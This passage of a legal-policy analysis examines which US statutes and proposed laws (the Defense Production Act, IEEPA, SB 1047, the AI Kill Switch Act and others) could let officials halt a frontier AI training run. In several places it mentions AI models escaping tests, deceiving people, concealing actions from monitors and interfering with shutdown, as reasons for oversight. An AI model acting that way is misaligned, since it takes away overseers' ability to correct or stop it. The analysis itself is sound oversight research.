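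Officials cannot use Section 705 to stop a run, but they could use it to learn that one exists and what its saved copies can do. They need to know both before they can make any of the findings in Title I. The statute has not changed, so Trump or a successor could restore the reports with a new order.

A company might object that the government has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defence industries. Commerce last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, according to Bullock and colleagues. When President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he said that using section 705 to collect such data in peacetime would intrude on the lives of business owners and workers. Biden's open-ended reporting requirement went further than those surveys, but no company sued over it, so no court decided whether it was lawful.

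### Renewed until 11 December

The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026, and later used the annual defence bill to extend it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Congress renewed the Defense Production Act again this autumn, but only for ten weeks. The extension was part of a stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September, after votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Senate's text, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December and changes nothing else, so the powers in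 Title I remain the same. In October the administration turned to the Act to raise petrol and diesel output, CBS News reports in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

If Congress does nothing before 11 December, the president will lose both the Title I powers and section 705. A few provisions do not expire, including the protection from liability and section 708. Section 708 allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust claims over those agreements. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could use it to agree on a pause.

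The 1950 Act also allowed the president to requisition property, a power that could have been used to take control of a data centre. Congress let that power expire in 1953.

A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the DPA for longer, to September 2031, and restrict Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies that the government has formally declared. The restriction would do little to hamper a halt, because the president can declare a national emergency on his own. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, and Representative Davidson of Ohio offered it in June as an addition to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

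### Sanctions law and the foreign threat

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. It allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" the use of property, and the Treasury can freeze a company's assets the same day, without a hearing. A developer's chips are property, and training a model is one way of using them.

But the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Officials could meet this condition if they had evidence that Chinese agents were about to steal the half-trained weights. If they feared only that the model would break out of the data centre by itself, they could still try to meet it, but they would have to make the strained argument that the real danger was what foreign hackers would then do with the model.

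A foreign country or national must also have an interest in the property. The Treasury reads "interest" very broadly, and courts have mostly accepted this reading. In December 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, while investigating its possible links to terrorism. The charity argued that it was an American corporation and owned its money outright. In 2002, the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the Treasury could freeze the money because foreigners stood to benefit from it.

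A frontier developer is less exposed to IEEPA than a charity that exists to send money overseas. Its foreign investors own shares in the company but not its chips, and its foreign customers have bought a service that runs on a finished model, not the one in training. The government would have a stronger argument if a foreign company owned the building or leased the hardware to the developer. IEEPA might therefore reach one developer and not another because they financed their data centres differently.

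Since 1988, Congress has also exempted "informational materials" from IEEPA, so the president may not use the Act to regulate or prohibit the import or export of publications, films, photographs and similar items, in any format. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A chatbot's answers to foreign users closely resemble informational materials, and a company could argue that published weights do too. The exemption would not protect a training run, because training a model does not involve importing or exporting it.

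The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA on 20 February 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Trump had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that the Act lists many specific powers but does not mention tariffs or duties, and he declined to find a power to tax in the word "regulate". Rozenshtein describes the ruling as an application of the major questions doctrine, but only three of the six justices in the majority joined that part of the opinion. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

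The decision probably weakens the legal case for a halt less than the case for tariffs. The statute includes the word "prohibit", so government lawyers would not need to read a new power into it. They would need judges to read "threat" and "interest" broadly, and the Court did not say how closely judges should examine either. Still, the majority held the president to the statute's words on a policy he had called vital to the country, and a developer's lawyers would cite the decision when challenging a halt.

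### The order on technology supply chains

President Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13873 in May 2019. The order lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit people in the United States from buying, installing or using information technology supplied by companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. Commerce's list of adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Secretary must first find that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic harm to infrastructure, or an unacceptable risk to national security. The order is separate from the supply-chain-risk label that the Pentagon gave Anthropic.

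Commerce could use the order to ban a Chinese AI model from American computers. It took a similar step in June 2024, when it banned US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and gave existing customers until late September to replace it.

The order does not cover an American developer, because no foreign adversary controls it. Officials could look for Chinese-made equipment in the data centre, such as networking parts or transformers, and prohibit its use. But Commerce would have to show that the equipment itself was dangerous, and the developer could replace it and continue the run. Commerce's ordinary procedure also gives the affected companies 30 days to respond before a final decision, by which time the run would be two-thirds complete.

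### Closing the station or cutting the power

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 sometimes comes up in discussions of an "internet kill switch". Subsection (c) allows the president to close radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. Bullock and colleagues say this power might extend to computers and servers, but think a president is unlikely to use it for AI.

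The argument for using the statute is that every computer chip emits some radiation, and most do so within the very wide range of frequencies it covers. However, the devices must also be suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress added that requirement in 1951, when it worried that enemy bombers might steer by American signals, and a rack of AI chips would not help a bomber navigate. A lawyer could argue that the requirement does not apply to every device the statute lists, but that reading would give the president power over nearly every electrical appliance in the country, and a court would be very unlikely to accept it.

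Subsection (d) covers facilities for wire communication, and the president can use it only during a war or threat of war. It applies much more clearly to a data centre's internet connection than to its chips. Cutting that connection would immediately take a released model offline. It would also stall a training run spread over several distant data centres, but a run inside one building could continue because the chips communicate over local cables and the training data is usually stored on site.

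Officials might instead try to cut off the electricity to a training run. During a power shortage or similar emergency, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity, immediately and without a hearing. Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, has used the section since 2025 to keep old coal plants running. During a winter storm in January 2026, he authorised grid operators to have data centres switch to their backup generators.

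These orders were meant to maintain power for other customers. Section 202(c) contains no express power to disconnect a customer because its activity is dangerous, so a court would have to find that power in the Secretary's discretion over how to "best meet the emergency". During a shortage, officials could defend cutting off a large data centre before a hospital, but they would not have that justification if there were enough power for both. The storm orders also show a practical difficulty, because a data centre with backup generators can run for some time without the grid. Some of the largest AI sites have their own gas turbines, so officials would also need to cut off their gas supply.

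A newer provision, section 215A, covers attacks on the grid. The president can declare a grid security emergency when there is an imminent danger of a malicious act against the grid by electronic means. The Energy Secretary can then order the owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure to take emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. If officials had evidence that a model in training was already attacking power companies, they could try to shut down its data centre as a protective measure. Their legal case would be much stronger than one based on a general fear of the model, although a "malicious act" presumably requires malice, and lawyers could dispute whether a model is capable of it.

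The Energy Department also holds the Defense Production Act's power to allocate energy. It could try to divert electricity from the data centre, but like Commerce, it would have to say who needed the electricity instead. If none of the statutes fits, the president would have to rely on his constitutional powers alone, as Harry Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown*.

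### Starving a developer of chips

A government can also slow training by restricting developers' access to what they need, above all advanced chips. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export the most capable AI chips to China. Chinese developers partly got around this by renting Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

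Commerce avoids much of the argument over whether remote use counts as an export by attaching the licence to the chips. Chips are physical goods that cross a border, and exporters are used to conditions on who may benefit from them. A data-centre owner in Malaysia, for example, would have good reason to drop a Chinese customer if keeping that customer put its chip supply at risk.

The rule could seriously delay foreign training. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule would not legally halt Moonshot's training, since the company could still use whatever other chips it could find. The United States has no direct authority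 over a Chinese company's training run in China, so restricting chips is one of the few ways it can affect one.

Export controls barely affect an American developer that trains at home. If it buys chips for a data centre in Texas, it exports nothing and needs no licence. The controls affect it more if it trains abroad, because the Commerce Department can attach conditions to licences for chips sent to a foreign site and can refuse later shipments.

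In theory, the government could also restrict chips at home. Bullock and colleagues suggest the government could use the allocation power to reserve scarce chips for companies that meet Commerce's safety requirements. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, so a president could also try to block imports under IEEPA, which expressly covers them, but he would again need a foreign threat. Either measure could delay next year's training runs, but the developer in the test case already has its chips installed and running.

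## Would a licensing law or a statutory pause give clearer power to stop?

Under the powers described so far, a company may train any model it likes until an official finds a legal reason to stop it. Under a licensing law, Congress instead forbids an activity, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and a regulator then permits it company by company. Training without a licence is illegal, so officials can stop it without showing that the model is dangerous, that a foreign country is involved or that the military needs the chips. The regulator can also suspend a licence it has granted.

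A statutory pause is simpler than a licensing law. Congress bans the activity for everyone and allows no permits until a later event, such as the adoption of safety rules, ends the pause. Either kind of law could cover training, though not every proposal does.

### Reactors, airliners and drug trials

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the construction of reactors as well as their operation, so a company needs its permission long before a reactor could be dangerous. A company normally has time to answer and request a hearing before a licence suspension takes effect. But under 10 C.F.R. 2.202, the NRC can make the order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or the public interest requires this, or that the company broke the rules wilfully. The company must then obey the order while contesting it. It can ask for early relief on the ground that the order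 rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error", but at that stage the NRC needs only adequate evidence, which is much less than proof.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC used this power to close the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. There had been no accident. The plant stayed shut for about two years. A comparable rule for AI would let a regulator suspend a training run over lax supervision, before anyone knew what the finished model could do.

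The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after two crashes, in October 2018 and on 10 March 2019, had killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The FAA said on 12 March that it saw no basis for doing so, then issued a grounding order on 13 March that took effect at once. 49 U.S.C. 46105(c) lets the head of the agency issue immediate orders in a safety emergency, "with or without notice" and without following the procedures of the Administrative Procedure Act. The legal step therefore took almost no time, and the FAA spent the three days after the second crash deciding whether the evidence was good enough.

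The grounding lasted 20 months, but it applied only to flying. Boeing kept building the aircraft through 2019 and had about 400 in storage when it announced in December that it would suspend production. A similar AI order would take a model out of service while its developer kept training the next one.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can intervene before a product is finished, which makes its procedure the closest match for stopping a training run. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the agency its plans, and it may begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way. Under 21 C.F.R. 312.42, the FDA can impose a hold by telephone and must send its reasons in writing within 30 days. The trial can resume only when the FDA agrees, and the agency must respond within 30 days after the company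 answers all its objections.

The FDA can put a clinical trial on hold if it poses an unreasonable and significant risk to the people in it, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. The second ground would be very useful to an AI regulator, because half-trained models are difficult to test. Under most existing powers that difficulty helps the developer, but under a rule like the FDA's it would count against them.

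A company under a clinical hold can still make the drug and test it on animals, though. If Congress copied the procedure closely, it would have to decide whether training a model is more like making a drug or testing it on people. If it chose the former, the regulator could stop tests that expose the outside world to a model, but not the training run.

A regulator also has to know what developers are doing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. An AI regulator without inspectors, or at least regular reports from developers, might not learn of a dangerous training run until it had ended.

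### Notice before suspension

The APA limits how quickly an agency can take away a licence. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), the agency must first tell the licensee in writing which facts or conduct might justify taking it away, and give the licensee a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. If officials had to do this during a three-month training run, the company could use up much of the time left in the run.

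The section has two exceptions, for wilful violations and for cases in which "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". Officials who wanted to stop a training run immediately would rely on the safety exception. The company could answer that a model that nobody outside the company can use does not endanger the public yet. That argument has become harder to make since the containment failures of 2026, but officials would still need some evidence about the specific model or its developer.

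Congress could exempt emergency orders from the duty to give notice before taking away a licence, as it did for the FAA. It could also have the regulator license training in stages. If a licence covered only the first third of a run, the regulator could stop the work by refusing the next licence, because the duty to give notice doesn't apply to refusing a new one. The APA would still require the regulator to decide on the application within a reasonable time. The stages would have to be separate licences, because a company that applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity may keep working under the old one until the regulator decides.

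### Licensing proposals in Congress

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. They proposed that an independent body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed developers would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents, and the body could audit companies that applied for a licence.

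The senators left out most of what an official would need to impose a halt. They set no computing threshold and did not specify whether a company would need a licence before training or only before release. They also set no penalty for working without a licence and no procedure for suspending or restoring one. They never introduced the framework as a licensing bill.

Two years later they introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

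The bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, so the department could probably ask for the weights of a partly trained model. But the department could not order the company to stop training. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so internal use does not count as deployment.

The department could not refuse a release either. It would test the system and send the company a report, and a company that had cooperated could then release the model whatever the report contained. An official might delay a release by requesting more and more material, but a court would probably recognise this as a pretext if it went on for long. The ban on deployment would end for each company as soon as it complied, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

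Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have meant the programme as a step towards stronger law. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee in September 2025. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

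*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill before the November election. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, promised to keep pushing a separate AI safety bill after a Republican objection stopped it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

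The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, went much further in April 2024 with a model law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which no member of Congress introduced. A new federal agency would sort AI systems by risk, and developers of the riskiest would need a permit before training them. The president, or for a limited time the head of the agency, could declare an emergency over a major security risk and order a company to stop work. Anyone who defied such an order could face criminal charges. Of these proposals, it best fits a training run that must stop immediately, because it combines a permit for training with an emergency power to interrupt it.

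### A pause with no fixed end

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had adopted safety rules. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans to the department before developing a model and would need its final approval before releasing one to the public. A licensing system would therefore replace the pause, at least for release.

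Once the bill became law, a halt would be very quick, because continuing the run would already be an offence and officials would not have to issue an order to a particular company. The penalties are also much heavier than those in the Defense Production Act. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business. States, not the federal government, charter nearly all American companies, so Congress would have to specify how this would work.

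During the pause, the Justice Department would presumably handle enforcement, since the agency meant to supervise AI would not be ready. Nobody can say how long the pause would last. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010. A new cabinet department would need money, staff and a Senate-confirmed secretary. A president or Senate majority that liked the pause could prolong it by moving slowly. A president who disliked it might quickly adopt minimal rules to end it.

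The definition of superintelligence is a harder problem. Sanders and Casar's summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might well find that some models already on sale in 2026 meet that test. The permanent ban would then apply to them, and the new agency would supervise their destruction. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors probably intend something narrower. But they also want to ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people or to modify the system's own functions. For years, researchers have seen models deceive people in tests. Unless the final text specifies how much deception counts, the pause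 and the ban would be hard to tell apart.

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder measures. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including an OpenAI safety researcher. Roll Call reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to act, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach.

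In March, Sanders also introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. The moratorium might limit the size of later models, but developers could keep training in their existing data centres, including finishing any run already in progress.

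### Voluntary review before release

Congress has not passed a licensing law, but since June the government has had a procedure somewhat like licensing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It has the director of the NSA decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before even a limited release to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

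Participation is optional, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. Heath argues in Just Security that the president could not have required permits, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it and courts would soon have blocked the attempt. The Congressional Research Service points out that developers might decline to take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The test also covers only cyberattacks, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens might escape review.

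Nothing in the order lets an official refuse a release. But Commerce sent its export-control letter to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, and other developers noticed. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was doing it at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. For those 12 days, officials in effect decided whether the public could use the model, without issuing any order that OpenAI could have challenged in court.

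The administration finished the framework in early August and has kept it secret. A source told Axios that companies cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Chinese developers have less reason to care about the government's favor. By its terms, the framework also does not restrict open models after their release. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, expects companies to come to feel that they must follow a voluntary system with many participants. The firm adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, because the criteria are classified.

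The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this the functional equivalent of licensing. That seems right about how companies behave, but the legal difference matters for a halt. Unlike a company that releases a product without a required licence, one that ignored the framework would break no law, so officials would have to use another power, most likely an export control. That would revive the arguments over whether use of a model is an export, and it would restrict only foreign users unless the company again shut everyone out.

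The White House Accord of 29 September does not give the government clear power to order a halt. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An auditor might find a good reason to stop a training run, but the company would still decide whether to stop. If the company broke a public promise, the Federal Trade Commission could treat this as deceiving consumers, though such cases commonly take months or years.

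### The case against licensing

Licensing tends to favour companies that are already large. They can afford lawyers and testers, and they can survive waiting months for a permit, which might ruin a start-up. The regulator may also come to depend on them. The FAA, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Ropes & Gray sees a related danger in the current voluntary system, where firms that become trusted partners get the most capable models before their competitors.

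Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts start-ups. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million, and few new companies spend that much on one model. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office said the rules should not keep out new entrants. But chips get cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers smaller companies each year. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Energy Secretary could not change the definition of a covered system until Congress passed a joint resolution approving the new one.

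Political favouritism is a more serious worry in 2026. An official who can refuse a release can ask for something in return for allowing it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that the government would hold models "hostage for political concessions", for instance by demanding that a company explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. The institute would rather keep the voluntary tests the Commerce Department already runs. Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats.

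These dangers already exist without a licensing law. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the June approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and quick review by a judge, none of which OpenAI had when it delayed GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Such safeguards would not stop a determined president from favouring friends, but they would make the favouritism easier to detect. They would help little if the criteria stayed classified, because a company could not then compare its treatment with a rival's.

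Critics also expect the United States to lose its lead in AI under licensing. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that restricting releases and exports could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors win. Nuclear power offers some evidence that licensing can slow an industry. The NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though high costs and weak demand explain much of the gap. Sanders and Casar would address Chinese competition through international agreements and export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause before an international agreement exists.

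This objection is much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a power to suspend one training run. A year-long pause would give foreign developers a year to catch up, unless export controls slowed them too. If a regulator suspended a single run for three weeks to test saved copies of the model, the developer would lose about three weeks, and its American competitors could keep working.

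## What do shutdown-capability laws require, and who could order the shutdown?

Some lawmakers would let companies train and sell models without a permit, provided that the companies can shut them down. A company would need the staff and technical means to stop computing jobs and cut off users promptly. People use "kill switch" to mean both this ability and an official's legal power to order a shutdown, but a legislature can create either one without the other.

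A developer can usually already shut down a model that runs on its own servers. No law required Anthropic to be able to switch off Fable in June 2026, but it switched the model off within hours. A legal duty to maintain this ability would matter more for a model that works as an agent inside many customers' systems, or one that interferes with attempts to stop it. An official's power to order a shutdown matters when the company and the government disagree about the danger, as they did in June.

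### SB 1047 and the attorney general

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it would not have given any official the power to order a shutdown. It would have applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, at average cloud prices. It would also have applied to companies that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing power.

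Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, as well as the model and all its derivatives, including plain copies and lightly fine-tuned versions, as long as the developer controlled them. Because the bill's definition covered training and the duty applied before training began, the developer would have had the means to stop a run from its first day.

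The developer also had to write and follow a safety protocol that described in detail its conditions for a full shutdown, so the developer chose those conditions. The bill created a Board of Frontier Models, mainly to approve regulations, but the board could not order a shutdown. The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the law and ask a judge for an injunction.

A June version of the bill was more explicit. It allowed a court to order a full shutdown, or even the deletion of a model and its weights, but only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The version that passed in August dropped that condition and mentioned injunctions only in general terms. A judge could probably still have ordered a full shutdown, since the bill also allowed any other relief the court considered appropriate.

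The attorney general would have needed to show a violation to stop the training run in the test case. The bill banned the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. That ban would have covered using the model to write the company's code, but not using it exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation. A broken protocol would have been a better ground. If the company had promised in its protocol to shut down whenever a saved copy of the model tried to escape from a test, and had carried on after such an attempt, it would have broken the law. The attorney general could also have argued that the company wasn't taking reasonable care to avoid producing a dangerous model, but that would have been harder to prove quickly.

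California courts normally expect anyone seeking an emergency order to notify the other side by 10 am on the previous court day, though a judge can shorten this in exceptional circumstances. So the run might have stopped within a day or two if the attorney general already had the evidence. The bill would have helped supply that evidence by requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and hand over the full protocol on request.

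SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies to be able to shut down whatever a customer was using to train or run models, if the customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model. This capability is useful when a developer that rents its chips cannot or will not stop. But the bill did not specify when the cloud company had to act, so an official would again have needed a court order or the company's cooperation.

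### Copies that the developer does not control

Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, argued that the shutdown duty would "shackle open-source development". She expected other developers to avoid building on a model that someone else might shut down (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A start-up that spent a year adapting a published model would be taking a large risk if the original developer could switch it off.

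Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the duty covered only models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The committee also assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Earlier drafts were less clear. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a definition of full shutdown that separately exempted copies people obtained under a licence open to all. The final bill was simpler, limiting the duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

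Given that wording, Li's objection is weak for a start-up that runs its own copy of a model. It is stronger for a start-up that builds on a model running on the developer's servers, but that start-up already depends on the developer to keep the service running.

The limit also weakened the bill because a developer that had published a model's weights could carry out a full shutdown while thousands of other people kept running the model. A person who downloaded a copy had no shutdown duty unless they fine-tuned it on a very large scale. The bill tried to address this danger before release by banning developers from making a model available if the risk was unreasonable.

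If an electricity company or a hospital uses a model to run part of its operations, a sudden shutdown may cause some of the harm that the shutdown was meant to prevent. SB 1047 required developers to take the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure into account "as appropriate", which left them to decide how much weight to give it, and did not require them to provide a backup. The bill also exempted developers where its duties would strictly conflict with a federal contract, so the shutdown duty might not have applied to a model in government use.

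### The veto and the laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that lawmakers should not choose which models to regulate by their size and cost, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That criticism applies to any law with a computing threshold, including some he later accepted. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, but he did not object to the shutdown duty.

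A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the focus on the largest developers but dropped the requirement that they be able to shut a model down. In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the new bill as a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. At that stage the bill would have required companies to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to have that ability. Under the final act, large developers must publish how they would identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but the response need not include a shutdown.

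SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models to some extent. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The attorney general can seek fines from a company that breaks its own published framework, but the act gives no official the power to stop a model.

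New York's RAISE Act does not require a shutdown capability, and neither did the version legislators passed in June 2025. That earlier version would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the revision removed the ban. Developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours, so a New York official might learn about a dangerous model fairly quickly but could not use the act to shut it down.

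### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed creating both the duty and the power to order a shutdown. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in a draft dated 13 July, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. The bill applies to a company that operates such systems, offers them to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year.

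The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off specific users or all users, and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup system. The backup measure addresses the critical-infrastructure problem more concretely than SB 1047 did.

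The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- a covered system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
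- its unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, keep the model's weights and confirm that it had complied, which inspectors would then check. Keeping the weights would help investigators find out what went wrong, but it would also let the company restart the model if the department lifted the order.

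A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order within 60 days. The draft does not stop that court from suspending the order during its review, so the company's lawyers would probably go there first. After a hearing, a company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

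The bill's sponsors introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Congress has not passed it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Could Homeland Security stop an unreleased model?

The draft does not include training in the list of things a company must be able to stop. An order "may include" the listed actions, so the Secretary could argue for going further, and one of the milder measures concerns how much computing power a model gets. But the draft does not define "shut down", and a developer could reasonably answer that Congress could have named training, as California's legislators had done two years earlier, but chose not to.

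Even if an order could stop training, the model might not be covered yet, because coverage begins only when training costs pass $100 million. A company training on 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would spend about $4.8 million a day and pass that threshold on the 21st day. Its model would be covered after a month, but a company using a third as many chips would have spent only about $48 million by then, and the department would have to wait until spending passed the threshold.

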